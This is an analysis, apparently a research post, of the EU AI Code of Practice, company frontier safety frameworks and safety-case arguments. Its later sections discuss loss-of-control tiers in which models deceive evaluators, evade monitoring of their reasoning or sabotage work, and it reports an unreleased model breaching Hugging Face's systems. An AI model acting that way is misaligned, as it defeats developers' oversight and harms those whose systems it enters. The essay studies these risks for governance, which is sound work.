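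This route weakens the link to criteria fixed in advance in two ways. A reference model from before July 2025 may never have gone through the Code's assessment, in which case it counts as acceptable because there are no reasons for concern about it. And if a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the provider to take the newer model off the market during that time, although Measure 4.2 would still apply if the newer model's risks were found to be unacceptable.

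### How companies have revised their frameworks

The clearest evidence of how companies treat their thresholds comes from their voluntary policies, which are separate from their Frameworks under the Code. OpenAI has its *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its older Preparedness Framework, and Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. Either company could loosen its voluntary policy without changing the Framework that the AI Office holds. The cases below show what companies do when they control both the threshold and the timing, and each can be checked against the Code as if the company had changed its Framework.

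OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it launched its o3 and o4-mini models. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. It concentrated on two thresholds, High and Critical, and dropped persuasion as a category because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. According to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model.

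Critics objected to both the thresholds and the omission of persuasion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, called the High threshold for cyber risk vague and pointed out that a model might give human hackers enormous help before it could automate their work. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but argued that OpenAI should still track it.

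The Code would have prevented the removal of persuasion, because harmful manipulation is one of the four specified risks and providers must define tiers for it. It might not have prevented the clause about competitors. Measure 4.2 has no exception for a competitor's behaviour, so a provider would have to write one into its criteria and justify why the risk remained acceptable. The provider might argue that a second dangerous model adds little risk once the first is available. It could not use Appendix 2 to support this argument, since a competitor's model with unacceptable risks does not qualify as a safe reference model.

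On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to narrow its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against model theft. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described the revision as minor. Eight days after the amendment, it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3 safeguards.

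A pre-commitment rule should catch this kind of late change, but the Code does not prohibit making it eight days before a launch. The substance of the change would be harder to defend than its timing, because Measure 6.1 requires a provider's security goal to cover insider threats, and the glossary's examples of these include senior researchers and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company.

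Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 dropped that commitment. As Williams and Freund explain, the new version also turned a demanding standard of protection against theft by states into an industry-wide recommendation.

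The rewrite also replaced the threshold for automated AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had mitigated the risks. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had previously used this definition for the next level up. The rewrite also dropped the duty to make an affirmative case. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult".

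Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it slowed down while less careful developers continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that thresholds with very burdensome consequences had given it an incentive not to declare that it had reached them.

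The earlier version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, stressed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and accepted that the company was responsible for making it seem stricter. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a "massive" change. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

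A signatory could not have removed the duty to stop in this way, because that duty comes from Measure 4.2, not from the company's Framework. It also could not have dropped nuclear and radiological risks, as version 3.0 did. It could have replaced the research threshold, as long as it recorded the change and justified the new criterion to the AI Office.

In a filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had also met the new threshold, based on its expected future models and overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The redefinition therefore delayed the finding by less than nine months.

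**OpenAI, August 2026.** The most recent case shows why banning all changes to the criteria could do harm. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber risk. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached Hugging Face's systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, set out stricter monitoring and isolation for models in training, and OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to include these measures.

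OpenAI announced a revision in the middle of an assessment, but it did not wait for the new version before judging Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified the model as Critical under the existing threshold. The Code would have allowed the revision, and an incident like the breach could have required an early Framework assessment under Measure 1.3. The Code would also have let OpenAI move the threshold instead of applying the existing one, as long as it could defend its reasons in the changelog.

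## Does the Code commit providers to a conditional safety argument?

A provider that follows the Code will produce most of a conditional safety argument, which is an argument prepared in advance that if the model turns out to have ability X, safeguards Y make the risk acceptable. The general part goes into the Framework, and the part about a particular model goes into the Model Report. But the general part can contain very little detail, and the provider can rewrite it.

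A structured argument that a system is safe enough is usually called a safety case. Samwald and colleagues do not use that term in the chapter, its glossary or its appendices, and it does not appear in the rules on Frameworks and Model Reports in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Whether the Code requires a safety case in substance is therefore a matter of interpretation. Four of the safety-case papers discussed below predate the final Code, so they could not cover it.

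### What a safety case consists of

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper by safety-assurance researchers, defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". A safety case has a claim, evidence, and reasoning that connects the two. A careful one also lists its defeaters, which are facts that would overturn the argument. For a bridge, the claim might be that it can carry 40-tonne lorries, and the evidence might be a load test. The reasoning would explain why the test represents years of ordinary traffic, and one defeater would be corrosion in the cables.

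*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies this method to hacking. Its main claim is that a model lacks the capabilities to pose unacceptable cyber risks. The template breaks this claim into smaller ones about how an attack could happen, which test tasks stand in for the steps of the attack, how testers should run those tasks, and how the model performed. According to the paper, AI companies already do much of this work but don't explicitly state the argument that connects the pieces.

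An argument that a model can't do something dangerous is only one option. *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four:

- inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting;
- control: the system might be capable of it, but outside measures prevent it;
- trustworthiness: the system could cause harm, but its developer can rely on it not to;
- deference: credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

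Tiers based on capability best fit arguments from inability and control. While a model is below a tier, its provider can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm. Once the model reaches the tier, the provider needs a different argument, usually about control. A conditional safety argument is this second argument, written before the model reaches the tier.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through an argument of this second kind, concluding that the safeguards keep risk below a specified level. When it appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were both reporting that their models were close to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so safe release might soon depend on safeguards such as monitoring and refusal training. Developers were already running large exercises in which testers attacked those safeguards, but had no systematic way to turn the results into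 an estimate of risk.

### How the Code fits this form

The Code spreads the parts of the argument across several Measures.

| Part of the argument | Where the Code requires it | Where the provider writes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition: the model reaches a level of ability | Measure 4.1(1), the tiers | Framework |
| Response: the safeguards for that level | Measure 1.1(2)(b) | Framework, at a high level |
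| General reasoning: why the rule keeps risk acceptable | Measure 4.1(3) | Framework |
| Context: what the model is and how people will use it | Measure 7.1 | Model Report |
| Claim and reasoning for one model | Measure 7.2(1) | Model Report, in detail |
| Evidence | Measures 7.3 and 7.4 | Model Report |
| Defeaters | Measure 7.2(2) | Model Report |
| Duty to reopen the argument | Measure 7.6 | Updated Model Report |

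For a model below a tier, the Code's requirements closely match the inability argument in *Safety Cases*. That argument starts with a red team (people who play the attacker) working out how the system could cause unacceptable harm. The team then designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans. The developer also has to show that its testing brings out what the system can really do, and that later improvements in tools won't make it dangerous. Under the Code, the provider develops risk scenarios (Measure 2.2), models how harm would come about (Measure 3.3), tests the model (Measure 3.2) with strong elicitation (Appendix 3.2), and keeps monitoring it after release (Measure 3.5).

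But the Code's version covers fewer situations. The inability argument in *Safety Cases* has to hold even for a system on unmonitored servers with ample computing power. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match at least the relevant attackers and the expected use of the model, so a provider could satisfy it without considering every realistic setting.

For a model that has reached a tier, the weak point in the safety argument is the link between the tier and its safeguards. Measure 1.1(2)(b) requires the provider to describe the mitigations it "would need to implement" at each tier. This makes the safeguards necessary for the model to be acceptable, but a safety argument must show that they are sufficient to make the risk acceptable.

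Measure 4.1(3) partly fills this gap. The provider must justify how using its tiers "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If its rule allows a model above a tier onto the market with safeguards, the justification must include some reason to think that safeguards of that kind work.

But the provider could also write a rule that postpones the question, such as "a model at this tier is acceptable if our safety committee finds its safeguards sufficient". The Framework would then contain a procedure but no prediction about any particular safeguard. The AI Office would have good grounds to object, since the rule could be met even if the committee approved everything. But the objection would have to rest on the word "ensures", because no clause expressly requires the provider to show in advance that the safeguards for a tier would be enough.

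The second draft did have such a clause. For every tier of unacceptable risk, Measure 4.3 required the provider to justify in its Framework why it expected its mitigations to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, with a margin of safety. The provider also had to describe the conditions under which the mitigations were likely to fail. Together, these requirements came close to a complete conditional safety argument, due before the model existed. In the final text, the provider doesn't have to state the failure conditions until the Model Report, when it is about to place the model on the market.

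### The evidence in the Model Report

The Code is much more specific about evidence. Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The provider must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with those of other versions of the model and, where applicable, of humans. It must also describe its risk modelling, risk estimates, and assumptions about how people will use the model.

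The provider must compare the systemic risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have brought out its abilities as far as they can. This comparison is especially useful for judging a control argument, because a large gap means that the case for release depends heavily on the safeguards. The report must also describe every safeguard and its limitations.

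The Code asks providers for the risk with and without mitigations, which helps with a confusion in some of the safety-case literature. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes as "intrinsic" both the argument that a system can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it and the argument that its training makes it refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training supports a much weaker claim, because an attacker may be able to trick the model into answering or retrain it. Having to give both risks makes the provider show which argument it is relying on.

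For each relevant evaluation, the provider must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents the provider from choosing only flattering samples, but five samples can easily miss a problem. If a software fault made the model fail in one run out of ten, and so look weaker than it was, five random samples would include at least one faulty run only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with more than 99% of the time for 50 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the provider must also include any run that materially affected its understanding of a risk.

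Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report to include any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. If no independent evaluator tested the model, the provider must justify that under the exceptions in Appendix 3.5. If one did, the provider must explain its choice of evaluator. Without these outside reports, the provider supplies both the safety argument and the evidence for it. But a confidentiality agreement could keep a critical report out of the Model Report, and smaller companies may give less detail throughout the document.

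Measure 7.3(4) also requires the provider to describe in broad terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how later models may differ in abilities and tendencies, and which new safeguards it plans for them. An AI Office official could compare this description with the tiers and forecasts in the Framework to see whether the provider is preparing for the next tier.

### The cyber example as an argument

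Suppose the invented provider from the earlier sections has now finished the safeguards for its cyber tier. The figures below are also invented.

The Framework states that the provider may release a model at this tier only behind a misuse filter, identity checks and account monitoring. It adds a limit: the provider must estimate that the model will enable no more than three additional serious cyberattacks a year. In the Model Report, the argument for release then runs as follows:

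1. The model has reached the cyber tier.
2. Without safeguards, about 200 would-be attackers a year would use it, and one in ten would carry out a serious attack that they could not have managed otherwise. That makes 20 additional attacks.
3. In tests by outside experts who were as skilled and persistent as those attackers, the safeguards stopped 95% of the testers and missed 5%.
4. Real attackers may find methods that the testers did not, so the provider doubles the miss rate to 10%.
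5. The estimate is therefore 20 × 10% = 2 additional attacks a year, which is below the limit of three.
6. The cyber risk is acceptable, as long as customers can reach the model only through the provider's own service.

Writing the argument out like this makes it easier to attack. The third step is about testers, but a hurried provider might have measured single attempts instead. A filter that blocks 95% of attempts stops fewer than 95% of attackers, because an attacker who fails can try again. With 20 independent attempts, an attacker's chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Unless the monitoring closes the attacker's account first, the estimate becomes nearly 13 additional attacks, before any margin is added. Readers could not see this mistake in a report that gave only the summary "safeguards blocked 95% of attacks".

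Readers can also work out from the argument what would overturn it. The estimate exceeds the limit if the measured miss rate alone rises above 7.5%, which doubles to 15%, or if the number of would-be attackers alone rises above 300. A provider that listed these defeaters one by one would miss that a combination of smaller changes could have the same effect. With 250 attackers and a measured miss rate of 6.5%, the estimate is 25 × 13% = 3.25, which exceeds the limit although neither figure would do so alone.

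The argument would also fail if someone stole the model, since the thief could run it without the filter or the monitoring. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives an example of a control argument with the explicit premise that nobody will steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Code also makes security part of the case for release and requires the Model Report to explain how the provider's security measures meet its stated goal.

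A provider that publishes a model's weights for download could not use this argument, because users could run the model on their own computers without the provider's filter, identity checks or account monitoring. The provider would instead have to argue that the model is below the tier, or that some other safeguard survives modification. Measure 5.1 supports this conclusion, because it requires safeguards to be robust enough under attack given how the provider distributes the model.

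The Code does not require this precision. The provider could express its estimates as "unlikely" and "high" and leave the limit of three attacks out of its Framework. It would still need to give a detailed justification, but the mistake about attempts and attackers would be harder to find.

### When the provider must reopen the argument

The defeaters that a provider lists under Measure 7.2(2) are only one of the grounds for updating its Model Report. Measure 7.6 gives these examples:

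- one of the conditions that the provider listed has occurred;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per task;
- people use the model differently, or build it into different products, to a material extent;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
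- new findings suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, or testing methods have materially improved.

Because each listed condition can later force an update, providers have an incentive to list few conditions or word them vaguely. But the grounds in Measure 7.6 are only examples, so leaving a condition out does not remove the duty to update. If a method for bypassing the hypothetical provider's filter spread online, the provider would have to reassess its safety argument whether or not it had predicted this.

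Measure 1.2 requires a new full assessment whenever there are grounds for an update. A provider that reopens the argument therefore has to apply its criteria again, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

The Code is less clear about what happens before the provider makes a new determination. In a safety case, a defeater removes the support for the claim as soon as it holds. Measure 4.2 depends on what the provider has *determined*, so on a literal reading the old finding of acceptability stands until the provider makes a new one. The better reading is stricter, because Measure 4.2 also requires action when a provider can reasonably foresee that it will soon find the risk unacceptable. A provider that knew its filter had stopped working could foresee that. Still, the Code sets no deadline for finishing the reassessment, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) identifies updating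 safety cases after deployment as a subject that needs more research.

### Reasons to doubt that this is a safety case

These requirements could still amount to reporting duties that only resemble a safety case. The main doubt is whether providers must prepare the argument in advance. A Framework could satisfy Measure 1.1(2)(b) with a phrase like "enhanced misuse safeguards and access controls", which almost any later set of safeguards would fit. The provider would then have named only a general category of safeguards in advance, and would write the argument after seeing the model.

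The Code also prescribes no template or notation. The second draft required a "clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence in the Model Report to the safety claims behind the release. The final text requires only a "detailed justification", which a provider could write as several pages of prose without saying which test supports which claim. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticizes the Code for giving too little practical guidance on turning its structural requirements into working risk management. The Code gives even less structure than the paper assumes, because the final text does not require the unacceptable-risk thresholds or quantitative risk indicators that the paper lists among those requirements.

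A plain-language argument can be just as structured and defensible as a diagram, so the absence of a notation does not settle the question. Vague reasoning is a bigger problem, and the second draft had some numerical checks against it. For example, it proposed that 80% of the evaluations a provider used for the highest risk tier should be state of the art, and that half of them should have been reproduced. The European Commission's third draft replaced such indicators with sharper reporting commitments. As a result, the AI Office more often has to judge the quality of an argument instead of checking a number.

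The Model Report also does not have to be the document on which the provider based its decision. According to the second draft, the first draft had required the two to match, but respondents objected that this was onerous and could harm internal decision-making. Legal departments might have insisted on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. That worry was reasonable, but without the requirement a provider can decide first and have someone else write the justification afterwards. The final Code reduces this risk by requiring the Model Report to describe how the provider made the decision (Measure 7.2(3)) and requiring the provider to keep track of its key decisions so that it can show them to the AI Office on request (Measure 10.1).

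Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers also have wide discretion over what counts as a good justification. Her first example comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused tasks in capability tests, and OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model was able but unwilling to do the tasks. This is cautious because it risks overstating the model's abilities rather than missing them. But it is still a choice about which error to prefer, and a reader could easily mistake it for a technical detail. In the invented example, a similar choice could decide whether the model reaches the tier in the first step.

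Her second example concerns safeguards. The same report stated that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. In the terms of *Safety Cases*, OpenAI was relying less on control and more on trustworthiness. Readers should ask for a different kind of evidence after such a shift, but they might not be able to detect it from a high-level list of mitigations. Martino Lena concludes that regulators should specify exactly where they want providers to justify such choices, even if they don't set the standard for a good justification.

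Finally, providers do not need the AI Office to accept the argument before release. This doesn't disqualify the Model Report as a safety case, because none of the definitions above requires a regulator's approval. But a weak argument can support a release until someone outside the company examines it.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* judged that developers could already build rudimentary safety cases from existing safety frameworks, but that safety cases for future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs. A provider may therefore define a tier for which nobody yet knows how to make a safety argument, and redrafting the Code would not fix this. The provider can still list planned safeguards for that tier, and the problem may not become apparent until a model reaches it.

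### Four things a provider might be committed to

Whether the Code "commits" providers to a safety argument depends on whether that means they must have criteria, apply them, keep them unchanged, or be right about the risk.

The Code clearly requires a provider to have criteria and apply them, and it makes the decision to proceed depend on the result. This goes further than many safety cases, which can present an argument without obliging anyone to act on it. The invented provider could not release its model if it estimated four attacks a year and its Framework set the limit at three. It would have to improve the safeguards, restrict the release or change the Framework.

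Because of that last possibility, the Code does not commit a provider to keeping its criteria unchanged. Some freedom to revise is normal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence as setting criteria in the planning stage and later evaluating the risk against those "pre-established" criteria, in an iterative process. Ziosi was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on risk assessment. The standard sequence allows a company to learn from one assessment and change its criteria for the next. But changing them to fit a result it has already seen defeats the purpose of setting them first, and the Code's changelog and justification duties protect against this only indirectly.

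It is less clear that the Code commits providers to being right about whether risks are acceptable. The justification must explain how the criteria "ensure" acceptable risk, and Commitment 5 requires safeguards that ensure it. But these clauses refer back to the provider's own determination under Commitment 4, and Measure 4.2 depends on whether the risks "are determined to be acceptable", not on whether they are in fact acceptable. Measure 7.6 is written on the assumption that a sound justification can later fail, and the recitals state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

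A provider therefore does not breach the Code just because its conclusion turns out to be wrong, but it must reach that conclusion using methods that are at least state of the art, rigorous tests and an appropriate margin. If the invented provider's model enabled ten serious attacks in its first year, the AI Office would need to examine how the provider had estimated only two. An unforeseeable change in attackers' methods would not by itself show a breach. The provider would probably be in breach if it had calculated a miss rate from single attempts and then presented it as the share of attackers who got through.

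## What tiers have providers set?

The signatories that have published tiers mostly define them in words, not numbers. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a tier for models that help people make known weapons and a higher tier for models that help create new ones. Google DeepMind separates its levels by how much harm could result, while xAI uses a score on a set of test questions. The definitions for loss of control are looser, and OpenAI's public document contains no tier definition for harmful manipulation.

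### Compliance documents and general policies

Company safety frameworks began as voluntary policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Anthropic and OpenAI have since written separate documents for regulators.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect. Anthropic described it as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The announcement listed cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but not harmful manipulation, which the Code also requires providers to address. The March 2026 version added manipulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine AI companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026.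 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since 8 July, remains a voluntary policy alongside the framework.

OpenAI's equivalent is the *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026, which is both its public summary under the Code and the framework that California requires. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

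Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, is a general policy that the company also uses to meet its legal duties. In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed the lack of a separate compliance document. Some of the framework's wording is close to the Code's. The last step of Google's process is a "risk acceptance determination", and Google decides whether a new model version needs a full assessment based partly on whether its new abilities could undermine the justification for accepting its risks.

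xAI's Risk Management Framework dates from 20 August 2025, six weeks after the Code came out. It deals with malicious use and loss of control, not with the Code's four specified risks one by one.

Microsoft's and OpenAI's documents are both titled *Frontier Governance Framework*. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* preserves a METR index that lists Microsoft's version from 8 February 2025. That was five months before the final Code, so Microsoft can't have written that version for the final text. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also includes Amazon among its twelve developers.

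Mistral has signed the Code and the general commitments from the Seoul summit, but it has not published a framework. It could have given the AI Office a Framework without making it public.

Writing for both California and the EU has affected how Anthropic and OpenAI define "systemic risk". Both illustrate the term with figures from California's SB 53 (more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident), which do not appear in the AI Act. Both present the figures as examples, so other harms can still count, but the figures are a poor guide to harms like a manipulated election.

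OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would be well within the risks in the compliance document but far below the harms that the Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent. What a company means when it calls a risk acceptable can therefore depend on which document it is applying.

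### Chemical and biological weapons

The table compares the four companies whose tiers are public in some detail. The entries for Anthropic's and xAI's tiers are based on the Future of Life Institute's account.

| Provider | Tiers | Evidence for reaching one | Safeguards attached | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Two: helping to produce known kinds of weapon; helping to produce novel ones | Mainly qualitative thresholds, with some reference to capability benchmarks | Required mitigations and a safety argument for each tier | Under the voluntary policy, the board and an independent trust receive the company's risk reports |
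| OpenAI, May 2026 | Three: minimal or minor help; helping novices create known threats; helping experts create novel ones, or automating the whole process | Preset test scores, then expert evidence and a "holistic judgment" | Measures suited to the model's capability and use; none listed by tier | Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations; the board of OpenAI Ireland has oversight for the EU |
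| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Two: enabling attacks that cause "significant" harm; enabling attacks that cause "severe" harm | Early-warning tests and expert analysis | Case-by-case safeguards for both; a safety case and stronger security at the upper level | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI, August 2025 | One threshold on an internal benchmark | The score, with safeguards in place | None tied to the threshold | No procedure connects a breach to a release decision |

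OpenAI's definitions are the most detailed. At Tier 2, the model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, whom OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI counts only help beyond what the novice could get from tools available in 2021. A company could test this by giving one group of novices the model and another group only the older tools, then comparing how well they do on safe substitute tasks.

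A model reaches Tier 3 if it either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can be connected to equipment and complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human help. These tiers appear to correspond to the High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which also distinguish existing routes to severe harm from new ones.

The fixed 2021 baseline has the advantage of including the risk added by models already on the market, which a comparison with those models would leave out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 4% with a competitor's public model, and 5% with a new model. The new model adds four percentage points relative to the 2021 baseline, but only one relative to the competitor's model.

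Google DeepMind allows the second comparison when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. The model would still count as having reached the level, but Google DeepMind could accept weaker safeguards for it. If every company reasoned this way, ten releases could each add one point, and the novice's chance would rise by ten points even though each release looked acceptable.

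The company would have to justify both this comparison and its security rules to the AI Office. Google recommends a security level for models that reach a critical level. But it may also accept security that matches what others apply to similar models, or conclude that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. The last option lets Google weigh benefits against risks, although the Code's drafters removed their own provision for cost-benefit analysis.

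Google's two levels are also hard to tell apart. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* applies both to models that could enable people with low to medium resources to pose a material risk of an attack. The levels differ only in whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe", and the framework does not explain the boundary between them. An evaluator could measure how much a model helps an attacker and still not know which level the model had reached.

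The public tiers are less detailed for nuclear and radiological weapons, which belong to the same specified risk. OpenAI's Tiers 2 and 3 don't define them separately. The company argues that nuclear weapons require scarce material and classified knowledge, and that it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. That is a good reason to expect less from a public test, but the Code makes no exception for risks that are hard to study.

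### From test results to a tier

OpenAI starts with tests for which it has set cutoff scores in advance. A low score on some of these tests can help rule out that the model has reached a new tier. A high score is not conclusive, so OpenAI also considers expert red-teaming, outside evaluations and the quality of the tests themselves. As an example of its safety margin, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that it had. It also treats the abilities a model shows in any one attempt to bring them out as a lower bound on what users may later achieve.

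Google builds in its margin earlier, using "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If Google concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the response may include moving the alert threshold. Some adjustment makes sense because a test can turn out to be too easy, but it also means Google can move the threshold after seeing the result that reached it, without changing the wording of the critical level.

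Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, describe applying a tier's safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", apparently the lower of its two levels. When a company applies a tier's safeguards by default, the exact start of that tier matters less than the start of the next one, where a mistake could leave a model without the additional protection it needs.

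xAI's threshold is the easiest to check, at least for someone with access to the test. The company developed the benchmark with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and included both benign and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also identified five steps in weapons development for which its systems must not give detailed information or substantial help.

But the threshold concerns the risk that remains after safeguards, so a model with expert knowledge could pass if it reliably refused restricted questions, while a weaker model that answered carelessly could fail. A model's score is useful evidence about its safeguards, but the threshold doesn't define a level of capability, which Measure 4.1 requires of a tier. If an attacker found a way around the refusals, the earlier score would no longer describe the risk.

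Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their tiers by capability, but their public documents do not give the scores that would place a model in a chemical or biological tier. OpenAI's Tier 2 is still measurable in principle, because it specifies who receives the help and what to compare it with. Google DeepMind's distinction between significant and severe harm is not measurable until the company explains it. Anthropic's tiers fall between these two in how measurable they are.

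Meta, which refused to sign the Code, has more explicit numerical criteria for some risks than these three do. Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026 uses a benchmark score to sort models for two of its three cyber outcomes, according to the Future of Life Institute. A model that scores too low on a simple set of challenges cannot rank above "moderate". But Meta has not disclosed any scores for chemical and biological risks either.

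### Who decides, and about which models

Public information about who makes the decision is incomplete. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can override them. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to end that power. In the EU, the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk. The GovAI staff member points out in the post that Google refers to escalation procedures but doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

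Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months under its voluntary policy, and independent outsiders may review them. The reports go to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose the board. This gives more people a chance to object, but sending them a report does not by itself make a release depend on their approval.

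The frameworks also apply mainly to released models, although Measure 4.2 covers development too. Anthropic's compliance document primarily covers models that people outside the company can use, plus some internal uses. OpenAI includes internal use in some cases, where a model might circumvent human oversight. Once a model reaches a misuse level, Google requires adequate security even during development, but it requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for external release. This approach makes sense for ordinary misuse, since outsiders cannot misuse a model without access to it, but it would not help against a model that caused harm inside the company.

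### Loss of control

That possibility makes loss of control harder to divide into tiers. The tiers have to describe what the model might do against the wishes of the people running it, and the model's behaviour during the test could distort the result.

OpenAI uses three tiers that combine independence with the ability to deceive:

- **Tier 1:** the model reliably completes complex tasks of several steps but lacks abilities close to an expert's. It deceives only in narrow situations and with heavy prompting.
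- **Tier 2:** the model's impact on complex, sustained work is broadly equal to an expert's. It can reliably evade detection across several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** the model outperforms top experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

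OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. The tiers do not specify how to classify a model that is strong in only one respect. For example, it is unclear whether a model that can do expert work for days but is bad at hiding its actions would meet the definition of Tier 2. Evidence is harder to interpret at the higher tiers, because a model that can evade evaluations may also be able to hide that ability.

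Google treats deception separately from AI research, with a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act unnoticed and to understand its own circumstances. A model reaches this level when Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The GovAI staff member calls the wording "notably vague" and argues that this may be the most important of Google's tracked levels to get right. Google defines this tier by capability, as the Code requires, but it can accept the risk of a model in the tier if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

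Two critical levels cover models that greatly accelerate AI research or automate it. For these, Google may also use evidence of how much its models are speeding up its own work. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to try harder than it does to get its models to do AI research. Such internal evidence may be better than a benchmark, but outsiders have almost no way to check it.

Anthropic's two tiers cover high-stakes opportunities for sabotage and the automation of research in key fields. The company refers to "capability and usage thresholds" in its voluntary policy, and a model's opportunity for sabotage depends on where people use it. The same model could have little opportunity in a customer-service chat but a great deal when writing the security software for its successor.

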